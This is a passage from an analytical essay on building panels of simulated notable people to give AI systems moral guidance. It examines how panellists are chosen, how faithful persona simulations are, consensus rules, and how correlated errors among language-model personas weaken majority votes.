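Dead candidates are easier to judge in some ways. They can't put on an act for the designers, and a biography may show how they behaved under pressure over decades. But the designers can't spend days with them, as the researcher planned to do, and biographers often flatter their subjects. Independent recommendations are also rarer than they look. If two friends who studied under the same professor both recommend her, the second recommendation adds little.

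The search for moral exemplars relies on a person's conduct as well as their reputation. Han, in *Why do We Need to Employ Exemplars in Moral Education*, cites a definition of exemplars as people who show moral excellence in every part of their lives, in how they think, feel and act. Han also distinguishes imitation, which is copying what an exemplar did, from emulation, which is working out the reasons behind it and applying them in new situations. A simulated panellist would need to emulate the person it represents, because Nightingale's reforms of military hospitals, for example, don't directly show what an AI system should say to a dying patient.

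Han defends exemplars partly by pointing out that AI systems trained on examples handle irregular problems better than systems that follow hand-written rules. That is a good reason to teach with cases but a weak one to fill a panel with admirable people, because an example in machine learning is any item in the training data, however ordinary. The results Han reviews also come mostly from tasks such as medical diagnosis and conversation.

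Admirable conduct and good judgement also do not always occur in the same person. A nurse who risks her life for strangers may give poor advice on how a hospital should divide its budget.

### The argument for a select panel

*In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* (Phlebas, 2011) proposed basing CEV on a small group of distinguished people rather than everyone, and LessWrong users debated the idea that year. The proposal suggested Nobel Prize winners, excluding Peace Prize winners, partly because they seemed a politically neutral choice.

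Some of Phlebas's reasons were practical. Scanning seven billion brains might be impossible, and many people would refuse. A small group of similar people would also have fewer conflicting wishes, making it easier for the AI to get a clear answer. These reasons matter less for a simulated panel, which needs no brain scans, and agreement among similar people is weaker evidence that they are right. One commenter pointed out that a lottery would solve most of the practical problems too. Phlebas then suggested a compromise in which distinguished people sit alongside people chosen by lottery.

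What remains is the claim that some people would simply do the job better. Phlebas doesn't set it out formally, but for a simulated panel it needs three premises:

1. Some people judge moral questions better than others.
2. Designers can identify these people without assuming the answers to the questions they want to ask.
3. These people's good judgement carries over to questions they never considered.

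If all three are true, a panel of such people should give better answers than a random one.

Most people act as if some people have better moral judgement than others, since they take a moral problem to one friend and not another. In the interviews by Klingefjord and colleagues, the process often ranked the values of people with relevant experience highest. Even someone who doubts that moral questions have true answers can accept that some people know more facts, notice more considerations and are less inclined to favour themselves.

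Nobel laureates may not be such people. Phlebas thought that dedicating one's life to science takes a certain quality of character. A commenter replied that laureates differ from other people mostly in intelligence, that CEV already asks what people would want if they were smarter, and that great science has no obvious connection with moral character. A plain simulated panel takes people as they are, so their intelligence and knowledge matter more than they would in CEV. The objection about character still applies to a panel, as the example of Shockley shows.

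People may find it easier to agree on who judges badly than on who judges well. The commenter wedrifid wanted to leave out "psychopaths, suicidal fanatics and jerks in general". He added that they wouldn't necessarily be ignored, because the people included might care what happens to them. Another user replied that one person's jerk is another's best friend, and that including everyone was safe because jerks are a minority and would be outvoted. Wedrifid called this a hope, since nobody had specified how coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would settle conflicts.

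The danger of including cruel people on a simulated panel depends on the consensus rule, which the designers specify. Two cruel panellists out of 100 can rarely swing a simple majority, but if every decision has to be unanimous, either of them can block any decision.

**Can designers identify them fairly?** If the hospital's designers believe that doctors should always tell patients the truth, and they choose panellists known for their candour, the panel will probably vote to tell the patient. That vote will only repeat the designers' own view. The alignment researcher's criteria avoid most of this problem. Without knowing someone's view on telling the dying the truth, designers can check whether that person withstood pressure, changed their mind after a good argument or had a financial interest. But he also wanted people who cared about "the good of the many", and a strict believer in individual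 rights might object to that.

Yudkowsky called choosing the panel by the programmers' own criteria a takeover of the world by proxy, and asked whether anyone would want al-Qaeda's programmers to choose. Phlebas was willing to judge that al-Qaeda's chosen group would be worse than humanity as a whole and that Nobel laureates would be better. But al-Qaeda's programmers could judge their own group better and the laureates worse. Phlebas's essay also gives some support to the worry about bias. Phlebas feared that the laureates' finer values would be lost among the "relatively primitive values common to humanity as a whole", which assumes much of what the selection was supposed to establish.

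Another commenter compared favouring one's own group to defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by acting selfishly but everyone ends up worse off if all do. Phlebas accepted this as a point in favour of including everyone and said it would become important if several projects were trying to build such an AI at once. The commenter then listed five projects that were already trying to build one.

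Phlebas answered the charge of arbitrariness differently, by proposing to choose a group that most people would think of unprompted. Game theorists call this a focal point or Schelling point. One commenter tested the idea by imagining aliens who put every human in a separate bubble, ask each of them to name humanity's moral spokesman, and kill everyone who doesn't vote for the winner. The commenter expected that most people, at least in the West, would name the Pope or the Dalai Lama. Others agreed the Pope was the obvious choice, but several didn't want CEV to start from his values. The commenter concluded that a focal point was probably a poor way to choose. People converge on a name because it is famous, so this method has the same weakness as choosing by fame.

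Leong accepts that choosing wise people is subjective, but he argues that the alternatives are subjective too. If a company trains an AI on ratings of how wise its answers are, someone still has to choose the raters and tell them what to look for. A list of names makes the choice easier to notice because people pay close attention to anything that involves status. Leong thinks this is an advantage, since the public should know that someone is making these important decisions. Different projects could choose different people, and the first panellists could help the designers find people they had missed.

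This is a good answer to anyone who prefers hired raters, but a weaker one to anyone who prefers a lottery, where the designers choose the pool but not the people. Visibility is also useful only if the designers publish the list, explain it and let others challenge it. If the first panellists help choose the rest, they are likely to recommend people they have heard of and respect, so a panel that starts out mostly Western and male could easily stay that way.

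Leong expects many of the choices about who is on the panel to make little difference, because different wise people would make similar recommendations and debate would limit the damage from a bad choice. He gives no evidence for this, and it assumes that wise people mostly agree, which is one of the things a panel is meant to test.

Leong says that when designers choose a person, they also choose how that person recognises unfamiliar situations and reasons about them, so a good choice should lead to good answers on new questions. He also thinks it is easier to find someone who was wise in a particular setting and adapt their thinking than to work out what wisdom is in general.

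Aristotle is a difficult case for this premise. He has the highest score in Pantheon among people born before 500, and philosophers still teach his ethics, yet he defended slavery. His careful thinking about courage and friendship did not carry over to one of the most important moral questions in his own society, let alone to questions from a later one. Leong's example of Warren Buffett and the Dalai Lama raises the same problem, since each man's wisdom may be tied to the life he chose.

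Designers could test whether people who were ahead of their time on one issue, such as slavery, were also ahead on others, such as the rights of women. But to score the test, they would have to assume that present opinion on those issues is correct. That assumption is reasonable for slavery, where hardly anyone disagrees, but much less so for the disputed questions that designers would most like to put to a panel. A good record on settled questions also may not predict a good record on disputed ones.

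The premises are therefore most convincing in a modest form. Designers can exclude people with a clear record of cruelty and prefer people who were well informed, open to argument and free of an obvious personal interest. This doesn't justify giving the whole panel to a small elite. Phlebas's compromise seems better, because the people chosen by lottery can reveal blind spots the distinguished members share.

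### Consent and surviving writing

Designers won't be able to simulate everyone they want, because living people can refuse. Leong treats this mainly as a limit on the quality of the advisers, but refusals also change the make-up of a panel. People who distrust AI companies, value their privacy or think nobody should have this kind of influence are more likely to refuse, and a panel should probably include their views. Designers could simulate them anyway from their published work, but they would be overriding people's wishes to create a panel that is supposed to supply moral guidance.

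A designer might use only dead people because they can't refuse to be simulated, but they also can't consent or correct a simulation that misrepresents them. Limiting the panel to the dead will also make it more male. At the *Age dataset*'s proportions, 100 names drawn at random from the notable dead would include about nine women.

The panellists also need to have left enough writing of their own, which being notable doesn't guarantee. The index that Laouenan and colleagues use counts the words in a person's Wikipedia biographies, which other people wrote. Pantheon includes more than 1,000 footballers. Much has been written about most of them, but few have published their views on questions such as deathbed honesty. Text about a person isn't neutral either. *Augmenting the availability of historical GDP per capita estimates through machine learning* (2025), which uses the cross-verified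 database, notes that cultural norms affect how different language editions portray certain people. A persona built from the Arabic article on a crusader might therefore give different answers from one built from the French article.

Socrates wrote nothing, yet he ranks fourth in Pantheon among people born before 500, because Plato and others wrote about him. A simulated Socrates would be based on Plato's or Xenophon's portrayal of him. For people whose work has several interpretations, Leong suggests training a separate imitation for each main school of thought. This would represent the uncertainty, but it would give Socrates several votes unless the designers made his versions share one.

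Nobody recorded the midwife's words as Plato recorded those of Socrates, so her judgement is lost if she is dead. The same is true of most wise people who have ever lived, because few of them could write and fewer still had their words preserved. The designers can interview a living midwife and build a simulation from the transcript, but they are only likely to find her through a lottery or a neighbour's recommendation, and she would not be a notable person.

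## Whether a simulation says what the person would say

Suppose the hospital's designers have chosen their 100 people, including Florence Nightingale, and collected enough of each person's writing to build the simulations. When the simulated Nightingale votes to tell the patient the truth, the designers need to know whether the real Nightingale would have voted the same way. A simulation's fidelity is how well its answers match those the real person would give. Developers who call a simulation accurate may mean that it copies a person's style, that it predicts answers the person has already given, or that it predicts answers to questions the person never faced, but success at one of these is poor evidence of success at the others.

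### Style, known answers and new questions

Style is the easiest part of a person's writing to copy. Researchers test how well a model copies it by mixing real passages with imitations and asking readers to find the real ones. If readers do no better than chance, the model imitates Nightingale's style convincingly, but it could still get her opinions wrong.

Predicting known answers is a harder test. The designers hide some of the person's answers, ask the simulation the same questions and count the matches. A living person can supply the answers through a questionnaire. For a dead person, the designers can follow Leong and hold back some of the person's writing. In *Notes on Nursing* (1859), for example, Nightingale asks visitors to stop cheering up the sick by making light of their danger. The designers could leave out that passage and everything else she wrote on the subject, then see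 whether the simulation arrives at the same view.

The underlying language model was almost certainly trained on *Notes on Nursing*, so it may reproduce the passage from memory instead of predicting it. Unpublished letters make a better test, if any exist. Designers should also hold back whole subjects rather than random pages, because the same opinion may appear in the next letter. Someone has to decide what opinion a paragraph of Victorian prose expresses, preferably before seeing the simulation's answer.

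A raw count of matches can mislead. Many questions have one very popular answer, so a model that knows nothing about the person will often be right. People also answer the same question differently on different days, which puts a perfect score out of reach. A fairer measure is

F = (s − b) / (r − b)

where s is how often the simulation matches the person, b is how often a guess made without knowing the person matches, and r is how often the person's own second answers match their first. F is 0 if the simulation is no better than the guess and 1 if it is as good as asking the person again.

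Designers mostly need a panel to answer new questions. If a panellist is alive, the designers can record the simulation's answer and then ask the person. If the panellist is dead, they have nothing to compare the answer with. In *Artificially Intelligent Political Agents*, Buchner (2024) had simulations of Winston Churchill, Karl Marx and Niccolò Machiavelli debate climate change and other issues, and asked five people to read the transcripts. The readers found the imitations convincing, though short on emotion. Buchner accepts that nobody can know what the three men would think today, so the readers could only judge whether the answers sounded plausible.

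Dividing a person's writings by date gives a slightly better test. The designers could build a simulation of Nightingale from what she wrote before 1870 and test it on questions that came up later. That would check whether her earlier thinking carries over to new problems, but only across a few decades that she lived through.

### Executives and a philosopher

In *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers*, Garzon-Vico, Komalapati and colleagues (2026) simulated chief executives of pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies. The executives are prominent, but the researchers did not choose them for wisdom and keep their names secret. They drew on video interviews, news articles and annual reports. A text-analysis program scored each executive's public words from 0 to 10 on the five concerns of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral attitudes into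 harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

Garzon-Vico and colleagues simulated 25 executives in four versions, each given different information. Every version filled in a standard questionnaire about the same five concerns. The figures below are correlations between the questionnaire results and the text-analysis scores. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match in pattern, and 0 would mean no relation.

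| Concern | Personal details only | Texts only | Scores and personal details | Scores and texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.18 | −0.31 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Fairness | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Loyalty | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Authority | 0.08 | −0.07 | 0.18 | −0.23 |
| Purity | 0.15 | −0.10 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

They conclude that a psychological theory makes personas more faithful than text alone does. The numbers don't really support this. The personas in the third column had the scores in their instructions, so the high correlations mainly show that the model followed its instructions, though for authority it hardly did. The text-only personas may have failed because the model misread the executives, or because the scoring program did. Only the executives' own questionnaire answers could show which explanation is right, and nobody collected them. The amount of text varied from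 80 videos and 154 articles for one executive to six videos and five articles for another.

The researchers then built 181 virtual executives from scores and personal details and gave them six dilemmas about killing one person to save several. They compared the results with those of 307 ordinary participants in a 2015 experiment. Participants who cared more about harm were less willing to sacrifice someone (a correlation of −0.21), but among the virtual executives the correlation was about zero. Garzon-Vico and colleagues suggest that this may be realistic, because executives tend to reason coolly about outcomes, but they also allow that the model may be bad at simulating emotion. Without the real executives' answers, we can't tell whether the simulation was accurate.

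An older experiment did have the real person's answers to compare with the model's. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on 15 books and 269 articles by Daniel Dennett, a philosopher known for his work on consciousness. They asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, and collected four answers to each from the model without picking the best ones. For each question, 425 participants tried to identify Dennett's answer among the five.

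The 25 experts on Dennett's work picked out his own answer 51 per cent of the time. The researchers had expected 80 per cent, and guessing would have been right 20 per cent of the time. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, and ordinary participants did little better than chance. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's.

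This was an impressive imitation for a model that is several generations old. But an answer only had to sound like Dennett to fool the experts. Two of the model's four answers to a question could contradict each other and both still sound like him, whereas a panellist has to cast one vote. A more useful test for a panel would have been to ask Dennett whether he agreed with each of the model's answers.

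### A thousand interviews

The best measurements of whether a simulation predicts a person's answers come from ordinary people, because researchers can question them at length and then question them again. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer ask 1,052 American adults for their life stories and their views on social issues, for about two hours each. The participants also took the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and repeated it two weeks later. The researchers first ran the simulations on GPT-4o, then used Claude Opus 5.5 in a 2026 revision, which also removed the questions being tested from each persona's material.

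| Source of the answer | Matches with the person's first answers |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Simulation from a paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from interview and survey | 72.8% |
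| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The original version of the study became known for a figure of 85 per cent. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of personalities, explains that the simulations matched people's answers 85 per cent as often as people repeated their own, not 85 per cent of the time. Even this sounds better than it is, because always giving the most common answer would score 75 per cent by the same calculation. The measure F, which uses the most common answer as its baseline, is 0.5 for the interview simulations and 0.67 for the combined ones. An interview therefore gets a model about halfway from that baseline to matching a person's answers as reliably as the person does.

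The simulations' accuracy depended little on each person's way of talking. When Park and colleagues removed it by replacing the interviews with bullet-point summaries, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 68.7 per cent. Removing a random 80 per cent of the transcript lowered accuracy to 67.1 per cent. The interviews contained direct answers to about one question in ten and some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. A notable person's writings may be much longer than a two-hour interview but cover less of what the designers want to know. For example, the designers would learn little about Nightingale's view of honesty with dying patients from hundreds of her letters about hospital drains.

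Participants also played five economic games for real money, in which they could share what they had, keep it or trust someone else with it. The extra information didn't improve predictions of their choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the combined simulations were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for demographic simulations and 0.28 for predicting the average choice. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people profess but not how they act on them when money is involved. This is a problem for designers who choose panellists for how they lived, because a simulation may reproduce only what those people said about themselves.

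Fine-tuning an open model on other participants' interviews and answers raised accuracy to 75.2 per cent. That method needs many people's answers to the same question the model will face, but a panel of notable people is most useful where no such answers exist. Three of the researchers, including Park, later founded a company that develops simulations of human behaviour. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company, but revised the study afterwards.

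Errors of this size can change the outcome of a vote. Suppose 75 of the 100 real panellists would approve an action, and each simulation gets its person's yes-or-no answer wrong one time in five. The expected number of simulated votes in favour is 75 × 0.8 + 25 × 0.2 = 65, too few to meet a two-thirds threshold that the real panel would have met. This assumes that the simulations err independently, but personas that run on one model often make the same mistakes.

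### Changing one's mind

Some designs also need simulated people to change their minds as the real ones would. Idealisation gives the nineteenth-century physician modern evidence, and deliberation gives him the other panellists' arguments. A simulation could state all his opinions correctly and still respond to new information in a way he would not.

In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) tested whether simulated voters change their answers the way real voters do. They used data from America in One Room, a 2019 event where 526 registered voters met to discuss policy. The voters answered the same questions before and after receiving balanced briefings on immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. Wali and Tayyab built a persona for each voter from 13 facts, such as party, age and income. They gave the personas the briefings and compared the personas'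 changes on 72 questions with the voters' changes. Only GPT-5.1 answered all 72 questions as all 526 voters. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 20 of the questions as all 526 voters, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 answered 20 questions as only 100 of the voters.

None of the five models matched the voters. The differences were clearest on five questions about people in the opposing party, such as whether they were thinking clearly. On a scale from 0 to 10, the real voters' hostility fell by 0.21 points, while that of GPT-5.1's personas rose by 0.50. With Claude, Gemini and Llama, it fell by between 1.04 and 1.42, five to seven times as much as among the voters. DeepSeek's personas hardly changed, which left them closest to the voters. GPT-5.1 did better on policy questions, moving in the wrong direction on 12 of 47.

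Wali and Tayyab think the models fall back on a stereotype of the persona's party instead of reasoning from the briefing. In one experiment they replaced the briefings with Wikipedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess. GPT-5.1's personas then became 0.75 points less hostile, so something in the policy material seems to have caused the earlier rise in hostility. But these articles shifted the personas more than three times as far as the real briefings shifted the voters, so some of the measured change may come from putting any text at all in front of the question.

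The comparison with the voters also isn't exact, because the voters talked to one another, while the personas in the main test only read. A version that showed personas each other's replies gave similar results, though. The personas were also built from 13 facts, and in Park and colleagues' study, personas of that kind barely did better than guessing the most common answer. Richer personas might respond more realistically, and newer models have replaced all five of those tested. So the study doesn't rule out that a simulated physician could change his mind realistically. But it does show that designers have to test how personas change their opinions separately from the opinions they start with, because GPT-5.1's personas started with plausible opinions and then revised them in the wrong direction.

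### What Socrates would say about gene editing

Suppose the hospital asks its simulated Socrates whether doctors should edit the DNA of embryos to prevent inherited diseases. The children could pass these changes to their descendants. Socrates died in 399 BC, more than two thousand years before genes were discovered, but the model will still produce an answer.

The historical Socrates wouldn't understand the question. A Socrates born in 1970 would, but he would have a different language, upbringing and education, and it is unclear in what sense he would still be Socrates. The designers presumably want something in between, the historical Socrates with his own habits of thought, after someone has explained the modern facts to him. Leong mentions prompts like this, which ask a simulated adviser, "What if you knew X?"

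Somebody then has to choose X. One briefing might describe children with sickle-cell disease and add that regulators approved a gene-editing treatment for patients in 2023. Another might describe the forced sterilisation programmes of the twentieth century and the scientist He Jiankui, who announced in 2018 that he had edited the embryos of twin girls and later went to prison. Every statement in both briefings would be true, but the briefings could easily lead to opposite answers. Including everything wouldn't solve the problem, because the designers would still have to decide the order, the emphasis and what counts as relevant.

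The designers also have to decide how much moral education to give the simulated Socrates. If he doesn't learn that nearly everyone now condemns slavery, and why, his answer may depend on assumptions about human worth that the designers reject. But teaching him this means teaching him modern ethics, and the more they teach him, the less his answer comes from Socrates.

Ancient texts differ on how Socrates might approach embryo editing. In Plato's *Republic*, he proposes that rulers secretly arrange for the best citizens to have the most children. A simulation based on that dialogue might support embryo editing and say the state should run it. In the *Apology*, he claims to know only how little he knows, so he would more likely question the doctors. Xenophon's Socrates advises people to consult the gods about outcomes they can't foresee, since someone who plants a field well doesn't know who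 will harvest it. Many scholars think the *Republic* presents Plato's ideas rather than those of Socrates, but the language model was trained on all of these works.

The question "What would Socrates say about gene editing?" probably has no single answer, because it doesn't specify what he would be told about the subject first, and different reasonable briefings would produce different replies. A more specific question may have an answer, such as what he would have said after reading a particular ten pages and thinking about them for a week, though nobody can discover it. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) sets aside wishes that are too unpredictable, and Socrates's view on gene editing looks like one of them.

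Other questions are easier. If the hospital asked whether its experts should have to explain how they know what they claim to know, almost any simulation of Socrates would say yes after almost any briefing. Designers can look for answers like this by changing the briefing while keeping the persona, and then keeping the briefing while replacing Socrates with another philosopher or with no persona. If the answer changes with the briefing but not with the persona, whoever wrote the briefing determined it, and the simulated Socrates should abstain.

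Park and colleagues ran a related check on their own simulations. Simulations based on demographics agreed with the real person 61 per cent of the time and with a simulation that knew nothing about the person 75 per cent of the time. When simulations drew on both interviews and surveys, they agreed with the real person 73 per cent of the time and with the uninformed simulation 64 per cent of the time. Rich material can therefore bring a simulation's answers closer to the person's than to an uninformed simulation's. For Socrates, researchers could measure only agreement with the uninformed simulation, because he cannot answer the questions himself.

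### Correction, rival readings and inexact advice

Defenders of simulated panels can fairly reply that living people don't pose this problem, because developers can ask them. Leong would also have panellists re-examine views that seem contradictory and write out basic reasoning they would normally skip. Dennett played a similar part when Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel, in *Limits and risks of GPT-3 applications*, consulted him as they compared ways of fine-tuning what they called a digital replica. According to Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*, he was an attractive choice partly because, unlike Kant, he was alive to comment on the answers.

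Corrections should fix many errors, but only on questions that somebody thinks to ask, and people build simulations to answer questions that nobody has time to ask the real person. The person's own answers also change. Park and colleagues' participants answered about one question in five differently after only two weeks. And people can correct their simulations only while they are alive. Dennett died in 2024, so nobody can ask him what he thinks of anything that has happened since.

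Leong proposes simulating a dead person with a separate model for each school of interpretation. The designers would have one Socrates based on the *Apology*, another on the *Republic* and a third on Xenophon, and could attribute a view to Socrates only where all three agree. This is more honest than blending the texts into one confident character, but it only deals with disagreement about what Socrates thought in his own time. All three models would still depend on the briefing for their views on gene editing.

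Defenders can also stop claiming that a simulation says exactly what the person would say. A philosopher might get an interesting argument from the Dennett model and judge it on its merits, whether or not Dennett would have made it. Garzon-Vico and colleagues offer their virtual executives to complement research on real people, not replace it.

This defence works for a panel that only advises a doctor, but not for one that vetoes actions or supplies training data. It also weakens the case for simulating particular people. If the doctor should accept advice because the argument for it is good, the hospital doesn't need to attribute it to Florence Nightingale, and her name might persuade a tired doctor to accept bad advice.

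## What consensus means and when it is evidence

Suppose the hospital's 100 simulations are good enough to use, and 62 give the answer that the system should tell the dying patient the truth, while 38 give the answer that it shouldn't. The consensus rule, which is the procedure that turns many judgements into one result, determines whether this split counts as agreement. Whether the split is also evidence about the right thing to do depends on how often the panellists are right and whether they tend to be wrong about the same questions.

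### Choosing a rule

Under a majority rule, the system does whatever more than half the panel supports. A two-thirds rule requires 67 votes out of 100, and unanimity requires all 100. Telling the patient has enough support under the majority rule but not under the other two. The panellists hold the same opinions under all three rules, so the designers decide what the system does when they choose the rule.

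Ranked voting lets panellists put several options in order. Suppose the hospital adds a third option, asking the patient how much she wants to know, and the panel splits like this:

| Panellists | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Tell her | Ask her | Say nothing |
| 22 | Ask her | Tell her | Say nothing |
| 38 | Say nothing | Ask her | Tell her |

As before, 62 panellists prefer telling her to saying nothing. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, describes four ways to combine rankings like these.

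- Plurality counts only first choices, so telling her wins with 40.
- Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first choices and passes those votes to each voter's next choice. Asking her drops out, and telling her wins by 62 to 38.
- Copeland's method compares the options in pairs. Asking her beats telling her by 60 to 40 and saying nothing by 62 to 38, so it wins.
- The Borda count gives two points for a first choice and one for a second. Asking her gets 122 points, telling her 102 and saying nothing 76.

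Freedman's own system uses a jury of reward models, each fitted to one person's preferences, to choose among answers written by a language model. It relies mainly on instant runoff, because language models often produce several nearly identical answers. If the hospital's system worded "tell her" in two ways and the 40 votes for it split 21 to 19, saying nothing would win under plurality. Instant runoff would recombine the 40 votes.

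No rule for combining people's preferences has every desirable property, and some developers choose one without realizing it. Freedman cites a proof that training a single reward model on many people's pooled preferences amounts to using the Borda count, which can give minorities too little weight.

Designers can also use trust-weighted scoring, which gives more weight to panellists whom the others trust, or let the panellists deliberate before they vote. Researchers have tested both.

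### Majorities that contradict themselves

A panel can give inconsistent answers even when each panellist is consistent. Suppose three panellists agree that the system should tell the patient the news if she wants to know and it won't endanger her, and otherwise should not.

| Panellist | Does she want to know? | Is it safe to tell her? | Should the system tell her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightingale | Yes | Yes | Yes |
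| The physician | Yes | No | No |
| Socrates | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The panel finds, by two votes to one on each question, that she wants to know, that it is safe to tell her, and that the system shouldn't tell her. Philosophers call this kind of contradiction the discursive dilemma. A two-thirds rule gives the same result, since each majority is exactly two-thirds. Requiring more than two-thirds would prevent the contradiction, but then the panel couldn't answer any of the questions.

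A developer who trained a system on all three majority answers would teach it to reason badly. To avoid this, the developer could have the panel vote only on the premises and then derive the conclusion from those votes, and the system would tell the patient. Or the panel could vote only on the conclusion, and the system would not tell the patient. Voting on premises gives the system reasons it can apply to other patients, but it can also lead to an action that most panellists oppose.

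### The jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave the classic argument for trusting a majority. Suppose n judges answer a yes-or-no question, n is odd, and each judge is right with probability p. If the judges err independently, the probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

summed over every k greater than n/2, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of n. The table shows what happens when each judge is right 60 per cent of the time, and when each is right only 40 per cent of the time.

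| Judges | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

A large group of mediocre judges can be very reliable, but if the judges are slightly worse than chance, the group is almost always wrong.

The theorem also requires the question to have a right answer. Someone who thinks moral questions have none can still apply it to the facts behind them, such as whether bad news shortens patients' lives. And the judges must err independently. If the hospital's 100 panellists were independent and each was right 60 per cent of the time, a vote of 62 to 38 would favour telling the patient by odds of about 17,000 to 1, assuming the designers had no view beforehand. (Each vote in the lead of 24 multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.) Hardly anyone would be that confident in such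 a close vote, mainly because the panellists aren't independent.

### Effective panel size

The correlation between two judges' errors, ρ, is 0 if one judge's mistakes say nothing about the other's and 1 if they always make mistakes on the same questions. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* gives the effect on a vote, so *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) is a convenient place to start. With n judges, the share who are right varies from question to question, and its variance is

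p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For independent judges the second factor is 1. The effective panel size is the number of independent judges whose vote would vary by the same amount:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) credits this formula to the statistician Leslie Kish. With ρ = 0.3, 100 panellists count as 3.26 independent ones, and 1,000 count as 3.33. Adding more panellists cannot raise the count above 1/0.3, or about 3.33. If the hospital's 62–38 vote carries only as much information as 3.26 independent votes split in the same proportion, the odds in favour of telling the patient are roughly 1.4 to 1 instead of 17,000 to 1.

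The formula describes how much the vote varies, which is not quite the same as how often the majority is right. *Odds Law* (2026) explains the difference. If shared influences make the judges less accurate on some questions but never worse than chance, a large enough majority will still almost always be right. But if the influences make most judges wrong on certain questions, adding judges won't help with those.

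For example, suppose each panellist is right 70 per cent of the time on four-fifths of questions, and 20 per cent of the time on the rest because the panellists all learned the same false belief. Each is right 60 per cent of the time overall, and the correlation between their errors, ρ, is about 0.17. As the panel grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 80 per cent but never exceeds it. A very large panel will also be more united when it is wrong, since about 80 per cent of panellists will back the wrong answer on the bad questions and only 70 per cent will back the right answer on the others. Requiring a two-thirds majority therefore wouldn't filter out any of the errors, and requiring three-quarters would filter out all the right answers and keep the errors.

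### When one model plays every part

Nobody seems to have measured ρ for simulated notable people answering moral questions. The nearest measurements come from panels of different models, or from personas doing tasks with known answers.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. A model was wrong if it disagreed with most of 100 human annotators. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models counted as 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right 72 per cent of the time, almost the same as the best single model. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected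 if their errors had been independent. Even when they were unanimous, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time. Human annotators also share errors, but to a lesser degree. Kohli's comparable figures for them, across three sets of questions, were between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges.

A panel played by one model could easily do worse, because all the panellists share the same training. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), three personas (a sceptic, an advocate and a subject expert) judged whether evidence supported a claim. Their judgements had pairwise correlations of 0.52, 0.65 and 0.86. At the average correlation of about 0.67, a panel of 100 would count as one and a half independent judges. The correlation between the sceptic and the advocate was lower on two of the data sets, at 0.29 and 0.38.

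Making personas more distinct can help a simulated panel. *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026) compared two sets of personas that judged how similar stories were. The more distinctly written set had a lower correlation (0.39 against 0.46) and gained more from voting, even though its members were individually less accurate. A majority across several models was right 75.8 per cent of the time, against 67.7 per cent for the best individual. This is the most encouraging result for a simulated panel, though the personas' errors were still far from independent.

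Other experiments found little or no benefit. *Stable Behavior, Limited Variation* (2026) had about 1,200 personas rate pictures of city streets, and five runs of the model without a persona matched people's ratings at least as well. In *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), telling copies of a model to use different strategies on math problems didn't produce the independent errors its designer had hoped for.

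The tests on moral questions measured how varied the answers were, not how often they were wrong. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,144 personas with 26 characteristics each, such as age, country and politics, and had them rate 131 moral scenarios on a five-point scale. With Qwen3-4B, all the personas gave the same rating on each of 17 scenarios. With CoSER-Llama-8B, the ratings covered nearly the whole scale. But in every model, including this one, a persona's politics explained at most 0.5% of the variation in ratings. On a personality test for which the researchers had human answers, raising the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 did little to bring the variety of the models' answers closer to the variety among people.

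These personas were invented combinations of characteristics. Models were trained on far more text about Nightingale or Lenin, and might simulate them more distinctly. A simulated panel of notable people could therefore have a lower ρ than these studies suggest, but its designers would have to measure it.

Using several companies' models removes some of the shared error. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested how well models infer what teammates believe. Copies of the more accurate models failed together more often than question difficulty explained. Mixing models removed that excess, but the same questions were still hard for all the models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per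 cent, although for 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 answered correctly.

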